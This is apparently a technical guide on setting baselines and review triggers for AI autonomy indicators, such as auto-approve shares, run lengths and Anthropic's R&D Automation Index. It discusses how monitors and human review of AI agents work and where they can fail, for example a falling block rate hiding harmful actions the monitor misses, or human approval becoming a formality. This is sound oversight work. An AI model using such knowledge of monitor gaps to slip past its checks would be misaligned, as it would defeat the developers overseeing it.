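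Even a frozen baseline can hide a change if the mix of users shifts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%. New users account for 70% of sessions, so the overall share is 26%. A year later, both groups auto-approve more of their sessions, but rapid growth has also brought in many new users.

| | Baseline | One year later |
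|---|---|---|
| New users' auto-approve share | 20% | 25% |
| Experienced users' auto-approve share | 40% | 48% |
| Mix of sessions, new to experienced | 70 to 30 | 90 to 10 |
| Headline share | 26% | 27.3% |
| Share at the baseline mix | 26% | 31.9% |

The headline figure has risen by only 1.3 points, although one group's rate has gone up by five points and the other's by eight. To remove the effect of the mix, the developer multiplies each group's current rate by that group's share of sessions in the baseline period and adds the results:

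adjusted share = (0.70 × 25%) + (0.30 × 48%) = 31.9%

This is 5.9 points above the baseline, so a five-point trigger fires on the adjusted figure but not on the headline figure. The size of the rise depends somewhat on which mix stays fixed. At the later mix of 90 to 10, the old rates would have given 22%, and the rise would be 5.3 points. The trigger's definition should specify the mix in advance so that no one can choose between the two after seeing the result.

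The direction of the effect also differs between indicators. In Claude Code, experienced users auto-approve more often than newcomers. In Anthropic's chat product, experienced users are 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply hand Claude an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A wave of sign-ups would therefore lower the first autonomy indicator and raise the second, even if no user's behavior changed.

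When there are too many groups for a table, regression can do the same job. In the *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap narrowed to about three points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, and was about four when it also controlled for model, use case and country, so adjustment can move a figure in either direction. Adjustment also can't correct for people who have left, and Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison omits those who signed up a year ago and gave up.

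A developer should not adjust for everything it can measure. Anthropic had Claude rate from 1 to 5 how much decision-making users left to it. In Anthropic's newest edition, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent product for general work. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. If users move from chat to Claude Code, autonomy increases, and an adjustment that held the mix of products constant would remove the change the developer wants to find. Adjusting for users' experience is safer, because a newcomer's arrival is not itself a decision to delegate.

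The headline share also matters because it determines how much work goes unapproved. If weekly sessions in the example grew from 100,000 to 300,000, auto-approved sessions would rise from 26,000 to 81,900. A trigger can use either the adjusted share, which shows the change in users' habits, or the count of auto-approved sessions, which indicates how much more oversight the product may need. The review should include both.

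### The Anthropic Economic Index as a baseline

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is a good test of whether a real series can serve as a baseline. Claude sorts conversations into five patterns. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, so their share of conversations is a delegated-usage share. Anthropic groups these under "automation" with feedback loops, in which the user automates a task and gives feedback as needed. The other three patterns, in which people learn, refine work with Claude or ask it to check their work, make up "augmentation".

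Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the directive share had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months, and that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. They suggested better models and growing confidence as explanations, but acknowledged that the user base might have changed. Three months later, the share had fallen to 32% (Anthropic, 2026, *Economic primitives*).

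| Data from | Directive, chat | Automation, chat | Augmentation, chat | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% | No API data |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 38.1% for newer users, 29.4% for older | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower |

The February percentages come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an unofficial summary, and PPC Land also reports the 53% figure. The chat shares don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the patterns.

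If a developer had fixed its baseline in January 2025 and set a trigger five points above it, the trigger would have fired in August and again in November. With the August figure as its baseline, the developer would have seen only a decline. Anthropic concludes that the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August spike overstated its speed. A single week is therefore a poor baseline, and one drawn from several weeks spread over a few months would have been less affected by one unusual reading.

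The classifier also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the March 2025 edition to Claude Sonnet 4 in the September edition. Appel and colleagues relabelled the September edition's August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, a check that is rare in published usage series, and found 45% automation instead of 49%. Directive use still rose significantly across a wide range of occupations, so the direction of the 2025 increase is fairly secure, but its size is not. If the January classifier graded conversations much as Sonnet 3.7 did, about half of the eight-point rise in automation came from the change of classifier. New users are unlikely to explain the whole 12-point rise in directive use. Given the gap between newer and older users in February 2026, even replacing every older user with a newcomer would add only 8.7 points.

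The reversal between August and November is harder to interpret. Anthropic changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5, and automation fell by four points, the size of the effect Appel and colleagues had measured for the previous change. Anthropic notes that such effects tend to be modest, but a modest effect would be enough to explain a four-point fall. It also notes that the shift was spread broadly across occupations, which makes a change in the mix of tasks a less likely cause. This does little to rule out the classifier, because a new classifier would probably relabel conversations in every occupation. The seven-point fall in directive use is larger and so more likely to be partly real. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as persistent memory and file creation, encouraged people to collaborate more, but it doesn't test this. Without a published rerun of the November data on Sonnet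 4, the two editions can show at most the direction of the change.

November 2025 and February 2026 are the easiest editions to compare for chat. Each used about a million conversations from a single week and the same five patterns, so the comparison is reasonable if the classifier stayed the same. The shares were essentially flat, changing by one point. With a million independent conversations, the standard error of a 45% share is only about 0.05 points, so a one-point change would easily be statistically significant. But a significance test doesn't account for differences in classifiers or users, which in this series are many times larger than the sampling error. The occupation codes also changed from a 2010 to a 2019 version, according to Business Data Solutions. That affects comparisons of tasks and jobs but not the split between automation and augmentation.

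Claude's autonomy rating rose slightly over the same three months, from 3.38 to 3.41, while automation fell by a point. The two indicators can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make. A developer therefore can't replace one indicator with the other partway through a series, even if both seem to measure delegation.

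The API figures for August and November 2025 are roughly comparable, subject to the same doubt about classifiers, but February's are not. Each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. By February, Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled traffic, and it splits one piece of coding work into many small calls. PPC Land attributes the sharp fall in automation to how workflows are classified. Anthropic uses the splitting only to explain why API traffic did not become much more concentrated in a few tasks as coding grew. That explanation is plausible, and the splitting could plausibly explain the fall in automation too. If it does, this indicator of autonomy fell partly because an agent was doing more of the work.

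The newest edition, with data from spring 2026, breaks the series more thoroughly. Anthropic now samples conversations every day instead of for one week per report, combines chat with Cowork, and has added a classifier for each conversation's output. The main text no longer gives a headline automation share for chat. These changes are sensible, since chat transcripts alone leave out a growing part of what people do with Claude. But a developer could not extend the old chat baseline with the new figures. It would have to start a new one in spring 2026, and could connect the two only by recalculating the new data with the old method.

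### Seasons and holidays

Daily sampling shows that personal use accounts for about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A 30-day window can contain eight to ten weekend days. If every day counted equally, that difference alone would move the monthly share of personal use by about one point. Windows of 28 days, or any other whole number of weeks, avoid this problem.

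Longer cycles can still affect a baseline measured over whole weeks. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply two days later. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to students' winter breaks and part to new, more casual users. If students and casual users delegate differently, such shifts will also move an autonomy indicator.

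The usual remedy is to compare each period with the same weeks of the previous year. This requires at least a year of data collected in the same way, which most AI products lack. A developer without that data can use a comparison group instead. Business Data Solutions reports that coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points in countries where they were in term. The break therefore probably accounts for about 7 points of the 12-point fall, and something else caused the rest. A developer can do the same for an autonomy indicator, for example by checking whether run lengths rose over a holiday only where people had the day off.

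A baseline period should avoid holidays and marketing campaigns. A baseline taken at the New Year peak in Claude Code's longest turns would have made the following months look reassuring.

### Products with no history

The baseline for a new product can only come from its intended use and whatever the developer measured in internal trials or a limited release. Borrowing figures from an older product is risky because they can be badly wrong for the new one, even for the same kind of work. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

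A better approach is to set a provisional baseline with an end date. For example, the developer might collect data for eight full weeks after general release. It can't yet trust triggers based on change, so it might hold reviews on fixed dates, such as after 30 and 90 days. Before freezing the eight-week figures, it should compare them with the intended use. If the plan assumed that 10% of sessions would be auto-approved and the first eight weeks show 35%, freezing that figure would make an unexpected rate the baseline before anyone had examined it. The developer should review the difference first, and either change the safeguards or record why the higher figure is acceptable.

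The first users are also unlikely to resemble later ones. Early adopters of Claude tended to bring technical, high-value work, while later users asked more everyday questions. Comparing users at the same stage helps. If users who joined in March auto-approved 20% of sessions in their first month and those who joined in June auto-approved 30% in theirs, length of experience can't explain the difference.

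### Changing a baseline

The developer will eventually have to change a frozen baseline because it retires a classifier, merges two products or finds that a definition no longer fits. A change made for good technical reasons can also suppress a review trigger. The procedure below is meant to allow such changes without that effect.

The developer first runs both the old and new measures on the same sessions, separately for each product, for at least several full weeks. It must do this before it loses access to the old classifier or has to delete the transcripts under its privacy rules. Appel and colleagues' rerun of the August data is a small version of this step.

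Next, it publishes a conversion between the two measures, which requires more than one pair of totals. In the invented breakdown below, both classifiers label the same 10,000 sessions, and the totals match the published 45% and 49%.

| | New classifier: automated | New classifier: not automated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier: automated | 4,300 | 200 | 4,500 |
| Old classifier: not automated | 600 | 4,900 | 5,500 |
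| Total | 4,900 | 5,100 | 10,000 |

It would be natural to add four points to every old figure. But the new classifier keeps 95.6% of the sessions that the old one called automated and adds 10.9% of the others, so the conversion is

new share = 0.956 × old share + 0.109 × (1 − old share)

The formula correctly converts an old share of 45% to 49%. It converts an old share of 75%, close to Anthropic's API figure, to 74.4%, so adding four points there would be wrong in both size and direction. The formula still assumes that the classifiers disagree at the same rates in every product, so each product needs its own parallel run. The published conversion should include a margin of error, and a trigger should not depend on differences smaller than that margin. Capability measures need similar care, since METR has also revised its time-horizon estimates.

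A developer should keep the old series available. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), its public data repository, still contained the March 2025 release about a year later, so outsiders could check newer claims against the original figures. Summary tables can't be relabelled with a new classifier, so the developer should also keep a fixed reference set of sessions, either synthetic or from consenting users, and run every future classifier on it. The set will gradually become unrepresentative of current use, but it will still show whether the classifier has changed.

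A change to the product needs different treatment from a change to the measurement. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, some people stopped manually approving actions. A developer in that position can keep the definition clear by reporting the auto-approve share both with and without auto mode. It should not use a conversion to remove the jump in that share, because the jump reflects a real change in who checks the agent's actions. The baseline should move only after a review has found that auto mode's classifier is an adequate substitute for the person.

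Someone with no responsibility for the product's growth should approve each new baseline. The record should include the approver's name, the date, the reason, the old and new figures, the effect on every existing trigger, and any alarm that fires under the old baseline but not under the new one. Such an alarm stays open until a review closes it on its merits, so that nobody can end an inquiry by changing the baseline.

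## Setting absolute thresholds

An absolute trigger fires when an indicator reaches a fixed level, so someone has to justify that level. Suppose a developer decides to review its agent's safeguards when the 99.9th percentile of run length reaches 60 minutes, and chooses 60 because an hour is a familiar length of time. Nothing in particular changes between 50 and 60 minutes, so the reviewer who gets the alarm doesn't know what to look for. A manager who prefers 90 minutes can defend that number equally well. Nobody can tell when the level is out of date, because it doesn't depend on any fact that could change.

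A developer can base a threshold on what was normal in the past, how much work human reviewers can handle, how far it tested its safeguards, or whether some form of human supervision has disappeared. Any of these is better than picking a round number, though the developer can still round the result. If its reviewers can handle 1.23 million runs a week, for example, a threshold of 1.2 million works nearly as well.

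### A percentile of past data

A developer with a year of weekly figures can set the threshold at the level that only 5% of those weeks exceeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auto-approve share averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across weeks. If the variation is roughly normal, the 95th percentile is 20 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 22.5%. If nothing changes, the trigger will fire in two or three weeks a year, since 5% of 52 is 2.6. This is the only one of the four grounds that fixes the rate of false alarms in advance.

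Higher percentiles take more data to estimate. A year contains about one week beyond the 98th percentile, so any estimate of the 99th is mostly extrapolation. Neighbouring weeks also resemble each other because many of the same people use the product in both, so 52 weekly readings carry less information than 52 independent ones would.

The main weakness of a percentile threshold is that it shows what is unusual, which may not be what is dangerous. Because the baseline is frozen, problems from the baseline year also count as normal, and a steady rise soon makes the trigger fire every week. A percentile is therefore best for deciding when an analyst should take a first look.

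### The capacity of human reviewers

Some oversight depends on people reading what an agent did, and there is a limit to how much they can read. The threshold follows from their working time:

threshold = (reviewers × weekly hours each ÷ hours per case) ÷ share of runs that need review

In an example with invented numbers, ten reviewers who each have 30 hours a week for cases and spend half an hour on each case can handle 10 × 30 ÷ 0.5 = 600 cases a week. If one run in 2,000 needs a person's review, the threshold is 600 × 2,000 = 1.2 million runs a week. The trigger applies to the number of runs, which can pass this threshold through customer growth alone, even if the auto-approve share stays flat.

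At 1.3 million runs a week, the reviewers would receive 650 cases and finish 600. After 12 weeks the backlog would equal a full week's work. If the reviewers spent less time on each case, the backlog would be smaller but the reviews would be worse. Delays begin before reviewers reach capacity, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the handling time, where u is the fraction of the reviewer's time in use. At 80% the wait is four times the handling time, and at 95% it is 19 times. Waits are shorter when ten reviewers share a queue, but they still rise steeply as the reviewers approach capacity. A trigger at 80% of capacity, or 960,000 runs a week, would be safer.

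The result is sensitive to both of the assumptions about cases, as the next table shows for the same ten reviewers.

| Time per case | Cases a week | Threshold if 1 run in 4,000 needs review | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 900 | 3.6 million runs | 1.8 million | 900,000 |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 2.4 million runs | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| 60 minutes | 300 | 1.2 million runs | 600,000 | 300,000 |

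Longer and less supervised runs probably take more time to review, and a larger share of them probably needs review. If the review time and the share both double, the threshold falls from 1.2 million to 300,000, and a developer that never recalculated it would be using a threshold four times too high. It is simpler to count the cases that need review and compare that number with the 600 that reviewers can handle.

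Some evidence suggests that human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude generated more code. A later company study, summarised in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents' working hours passed those of human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. These agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, though this figure may overstate the shortage because an agent also waits when its user has gone home.

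A capacity threshold matters most for agents that never wait for a person. When agents have to ask before continuing, they remain under a person's control, and a shortage of human attention mostly slows the work down. Once the developer lets them continue without asking, the same shortage reduces oversight.

### The range over which the developer tested its safeguards

A developer may know that its monitoring catches most planted harmful actions in runs of up to an hour, but know nothing about longer runs. The monitor might work equally well at 90 minutes, or it might lose track of what the user originally asked for. The longest run length tested is a sensible threshold because the developer has no evidence beyond it, even if the danger doesn't increase at that point. Capabilities can also reach the limit of what existing tests measure. METR, for example, placed Claude Mythos Preview at the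 upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

A practical advantage of this basis over the others is that the developer can justify raising the threshold by running more tests. If the monitor performs as well on two-hour runs, the developer can raise the limit to two hours. The reviewer also knows what to do when the threshold is crossed.

The developer still has to decide how much use may fall outside the tested range. When the 99.9th percentile reaches 60 minutes, one turn in 1,000 is longer than anything in the tests. On a product with ten million turns a week, that is 10,000 such turns a week. This may be tolerable for code that people can restore, but for payments the developer might set the threshold on the number of turns beyond the range and accept only a handful. The range also has dimensions other than length. Tests on hour-long runs that touched one code repository are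 weak evidence about runs of the same length with access to customer records.

### A qualitative change in supervision

For some changes, the threshold is the first occurrence, so setting it requires no forecast or capacity estimate. Examples are the first session in which no person takes part, the first agent that can spend money without approval, and the first time a live product includes an agent's work that no one has read. At that point, a safeguard that depended on a person stops working altogether, even if only a small share of sessions is affected.

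The first case is hard to recognise. If a classifier wrongly reports that no person was present in 0.1% of sessions, a developer with a million sessions will get 1,000 false reports, and a trigger set at "any" will fire immediately. Records of permissions are more reliable than a classifier's reading of transcripts, because the developer's own system has to grant the permission. But permissions show only whether a person could intervene, and the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment rarely did so when it mattered. The trigger should therefore also fire when tests show that a person's approval has become a formality, for example when reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted faults. The figure of one half is invented and would need its own justification, such as being the lowest catch rate at which the developer's other safeguards can make up the difference.

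### Firing early enough to act

A limit marks the level at which new safeguards should already be working. If the review starts only when the indicator reaches the limit, the indicator keeps growing while people investigate. The developer can correct for this if it has a rough idea of the growth rate. Let D be the time in which the indicator doubles and T the time needed to review the change and respond. An indicator that starts at the threshold and doubles every D days will, after T days, have reached

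threshold × 2^(T/D)

That value must not exceed the limit. Setting the two equal and solving for the threshold gives

threshold = limit × 2^(−T/D)

Suppose the tests cover runs of up to 60 minutes. An analyst check of five working days and a formal review of 30 working days take seven weeks, and releasing a fix takes another week, so T is 56 days. If D is 118 days, roughly the doubling time of Claude Code's longest turns in late 2025, the threshold is 60 × 2^(−56/118), or about 43 minutes. A developer that waited until runs reached 60 minutes to start the check would face runs of about 83 minutes by the time its fix was ready.

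Based on Anthropic's published figures, a 43-minute trigger would have fired around the turn of the year. The indicator then declined without reaching 60 minutes, so the review would have been unnecessary in hindsight. This can happen with any threshold that assumes growth will continue.

| Time to review and respond (T) | D = 59 days | D = 118 days | D = 236 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 43 minutes | 51 minutes | 55 minutes |
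| 56 days | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 112 days | 16 minutes | 31 minutes | 43 minutes |

Only the ratio of T to D matters, so halving the response time helps as much as halving the growth rate, and a developer can usually do more about the response time. T also has to include the delay before anyone sees the figure. With monthly checks, the indicator may pass the threshold up to 30 days before anyone notices, which raises T to 86 days and lowers the threshold to about 36 minutes. The estimate of D should lean towards the short end of the plausible range, because if the true doubling time is 59 days, a 43-minute threshold gives only 28 days of warning.

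The formula assumes steady exponential growth. For linear growth, the threshold is the limit minus T times the daily rise, or about 49 minutes at a rise of 0.2 minutes a day. Neither version helps with sudden jumps. When a developer changes a default setting, the indicator can pass both the early-warning level and the limit on the same day, so the review has to come before the change. Shares can't exceed 100%, so the usual adjustment is to apply the formula to the odds (the share divided by the remainder) and convert the result back to a share.

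### The R&D Automation Index

The most prominent candidate for an absolute threshold on autonomy measures work inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, and at what level of independence. It also included figures on the oversight of Anthropic's agents and the allocation of its computing power.

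The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks, but its entries for computer researchers are too broad to show what AI has taken over. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, in six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic applied the scale to records of its own work and calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

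| Level | Epoch AI's description, shortened | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally convenient, but the work stays the same | |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions | About 65% or more |
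| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | None |

Mint reports the 26% figure, a total of over 90% for AL3 and above, and no AL5 work. The other shares are calculated by subtraction. The AL4 share was under 1% in February. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figure on 17 October.

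Both the scale and the ratings are rough. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and expects others to find better ways of making them. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for a modest change in grading to explain, so we can be fairly confident that the share rose. A change in grading could explain a difference between 26% and 30%, since a change of classifier shifted Anthropic's figures for chat by four points.

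AL3 is no longer useful as a threshold, because a trigger on it would fire permanently. The share of work at AL4 is more promising, but the developer needs a reason for choosing a particular limit. A limit of 50% would mean that Claude leads half the work, which doesn't show that any safeguard fails at that point. The definition of AL4 suggests a better basis, since it requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the work. The developer could estimate how much work its staff can supervise in that way and set the limit where the AL4 workload reaches that amount.

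Even a 50% limit would have required action by August. The odds of AL4 work rose from at most 1 to 99 in February to 26 to 74 in August, which implies that they doubled every 35 days or faster. At that rate, the early-warning level that leaves 56 days to respond before a 50% limit is about 25%, and the August reading of 26% was already above it. Two readings are weak evidence for a growth rate, particularly when the first is close to zero, but a developer would still be wrong to treat 26% as comfortably below 50%.

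AL5 is a qualitative change, so the natural threshold is the first task to reach it. Epoch AI's definition allows "little or no human involvement", while Anthropic's, as Mint reports it, describes an AI that finds a problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and deploys the solution without a person. Under Anthropic's stricter wording, a task could stay at AL4 because one employee glances at the result and clicks "approve". A developer that wants AL5 to work as a threshold should use Epoch AI's wording and check how much the approvers read.

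It should also decide which tasks matter most. IFP, a think tank, proposes first specifying which automated R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks, then setting thresholds for them through careful analysis. If work exceeded a threshold, incentives would push resources towards spreading existing AI capabilities or making further automation safer. An AL5 task that formats charts would then need no response, but one that changes how other agents are monitored would. Epoch AI warns, however, that future systems may make progress by routes that don't resemble human research at all. The index could then stay low because it didn't cover the important work.

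### What the oversight figures can support

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A separate system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

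Coverage is the easiest of these figures to turn into a threshold. If the monitor is supposed to see every action, any coverage below 100% means a safeguard is missing. The block rate is much harder to interpret, because a fall could mean that agents are behaving better or that they are doing harmful things the monitor doesn't recognise. Telling these apart requires planting harmful actions to test whether the monitor catches them.

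The 50 cases that humans review each week take 25 hours at half an hour each. That is less than one reviewer's week in the earlier example, so human capacity doesn't look exhausted. Business Today gives the flag rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and about one human review per one or two million. The number of human reviews is a poor indicator of capacity if staff take the top 50 from a ranked list, because it will stay at 50 however much worse the cases become. A better trigger would set a minimum severity for human review in advance and count the cases that exceed it.

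### Fixed levels and uncertain measurements

Anthropic's safety framework contains a fixed level for the speed of AI progress, and the disagreement over whether the company has reached it shows what needs to be defined in advance when setting an absolute threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this level. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has.

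Her main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2.0 has therefore been reached if the rule uses the upper end of the interval, but not if it uses the central estimate or the lower end. METR also compared the past year with the period before October 2025, whereas the framework refers to a time before AI contributed much, and the rates in those two periods may differ.

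Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other companies accelerate too. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the framework.

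A trigger should specify which figure must pass the threshold. Because a review is less burdensome than a restriction, it could start when the upper end of the interval passes the threshold, with restrictions starting only when the central estimate does. Under this rule, METR's figures would already have triggered a review.

It also matters which quantity the threshold applies to. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Discovering methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where output varies with the square root of each, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra puts the current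 figure at perhaps ten, because improvements get harder to find. These numbers depend heavily on her model, and the similar figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff is an informal self-report. The direction of the argument is still sound, so "twice as fast" is a late threshold for anyone concerned about how much research people can still follow.

### Colour bands for nuclear reactors

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used fixed thresholds to decide how closely to inspect power plants under its Reactor Oversight Process. Each quarter, plant operators report performance indicators, and the NRC assigns each one a colour. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year's running time.

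| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Ground for the lower boundary | What it generally leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | None needed | Routine inspection; the operator fixes problems itself |
| White | Over 3, up to 6 | Industry history | An additional inspection of the cause and the operator's remedy |
| Yellow | Over 6, up to 25 | Risk analysis | A broader inspection, including whether the problem extends further |
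| Red | Over 25 | Risk analysis | An extensive inspection, senior NRC involvement and possibly formal orders |

The NRC set the boundary between green and white so that roughly 95% of American plants would have been green, based on their record in the 1990s. A white result therefore identifies an outlier without implying that the plant is dangerous. The NRC set the two higher boundaries using probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how combinations of failures could damage a reactor's core. Yellow begins where the extra chance of core damage reaches about 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and red where it reaches about 1 in 10,000. The indicator for unplanned changes in power has only a white level, because the risk models gave no basis for higher ones.

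Several white results can also lead to the same response as one yellow. Inspectors' findings receive colours too and count alongside the indicators, so a plant can't avoid attention just by reporting good numbers. Even a red result doesn't shut a plant automatically, and the NRC decides separately whether it still has enough confidence in the operator.

Like the NRC, an AI developer can use history to decide when to look and require stronger evidence to decide when to intervene, but it can't derive its thresholds the way the NRC did. The NRC had decades of operating records from about a hundred broadly similar reactors, while a developer has a few products that change every few weeks. The NRC's models connect shutdowns to core damage through known physical systems, and no comparable model connects run length to harm. Emergency shutdowns are also unwanted in themselves, whereas longer runs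 are often what customers are paying for. Finally, the NRC assigns the colours as an independent regulator with its own inspectors at every plant, while a developer that adopts bands voluntarily would be grading itself.

A plant could also be unsafe while its indicators were green. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant's performance indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid, and fixed thresholds can't catch a danger that no indicator measures.

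A developer's bands for run length might look like this. The 32-minute and 60-minute figures are invented, and the 43-minute figure comes from the early-warning formula.

| 99.9th percentile of run length | Ground | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 95th percentile of weekly values in the baseline period | Analyst check |
| 43 minutes | 56 days' warning before runs leave the tested range | Formal review, with new tests on longer runs |
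| 60 minutes | End of the tested range | Hold on expansion until the tests cover longer runs |

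## Setting rate-of-change triggers

A rate-of-change trigger fires when an indicator moves too far within a fixed period, whatever its level, so it can warn a developer while the level still looks safe. Suppose the longest turns in Claude Code grew at a constant percentage rate from 25 minutes in late September 2025 to 45 minutes about 100 days later. An absolute trigger at 43 minutes would have fired after about 92 days. A trigger set at a 15% rise in 30 days (an invented figure) would have fired after 30 days, when those turns still lasted just under 30 minutes.

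A rate trigger misses slow, steady growth. An indicator that rises by 14% every 30 days would never set this one off, even though it would grow almost fivefold in a year. Rolling baselines have the same drawback, because in both cases the point of comparison moves up with the indicator. A developer therefore needs an absolute trigger as well.

The developer could also use the absolute trigger to choose the rate. The 43-minute threshold gives enough warning only if run length doubles no faster than every 118 days, so the rate trigger could fire when the doubling time falls below 118 days. The reviewer would first recalculate the 43-minute threshold.

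### Fast growth and unexpected growth

Growth that is too fast for the safeguards is a different problem from growth that is faster than the developer expected, and either can occur without the other. If a developer had extended the Claude Code trend from early January, its forecast for 100 days later would have been 45 × 2^(100/118), or 81 minutes. A reading of 81 minutes would have matched the forecast but been far outside a tested range of 60 minutes. In another product, the auto-approve share might rise from 20% to 22% when the developer expected no change. The safeguards would still be adequate, but the developer would have learned that it misunderstands how people use the product.

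Developers set the threshold for a fast-growth trigger according to how long they need to respond. For unexpected growth, they base it on a forecast, which they must record before the data arrive. A team can easily avoid reviews by predicting rapid growth and then meeting its prediction, so an accurate forecast should never cancel an alarm about speed.

The "twice as fast" level in Anthropic's safety framework resembles a trigger for unexpected growth. The dispute over it shows how hard it can be to agree on the earlier rate used for comparison.

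### Points, ratios and odds

The scale used to measure a change can determine whether it looks fast. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If February's figure was 1%, the share rose by 25 percentage points, or 26-fold, and the odds rose about 35-fold, from 1 ÷ 99 to 26 ÷ 74. The table compares this rise with three invented changes.

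| Change in share | Percentage points | Ratio | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% to 26% | 25 | 26 | 35 |
| 26% to 51% | 25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 11 |

Percentage points are the best scale for measuring changes in workload. On a product with a million sessions a week, each one-point increase adds 10,000 sessions that someone may have to oversee, whatever the starting share.

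Ratios work well for quantities with no upper limit, such as run length or the number of agents at work, but badly for shares. Near zero, a tiny difference in the starting value can change the ratio a lot. If February's share was really 0.5%, the rise was 52-fold instead of 26-fold, although the change in points is almost the same. Near 100%, ratios make large changes in oversight look small. When the auto-approve share goes from 90% to 99%, it grows by only a tenth, but the share of sessions with manual approval falls by nine tenths. The odds of auto-approval reflect this change better, rising from 9 to 99.

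A reasonable default is to measure changes in run length as ratios and changes in shares on the odds scale, with a minimum change in percentage points for shares so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doesn't start a review. The trigger's definition should specify the scale in advance.

### Estimating a doubling time

For a quantity that grows by a roughly constant percentage, the doubling time is easier to interpret than a daily rate. With two readings taken t days apart, it is

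doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(later reading ÷ earlier reading)

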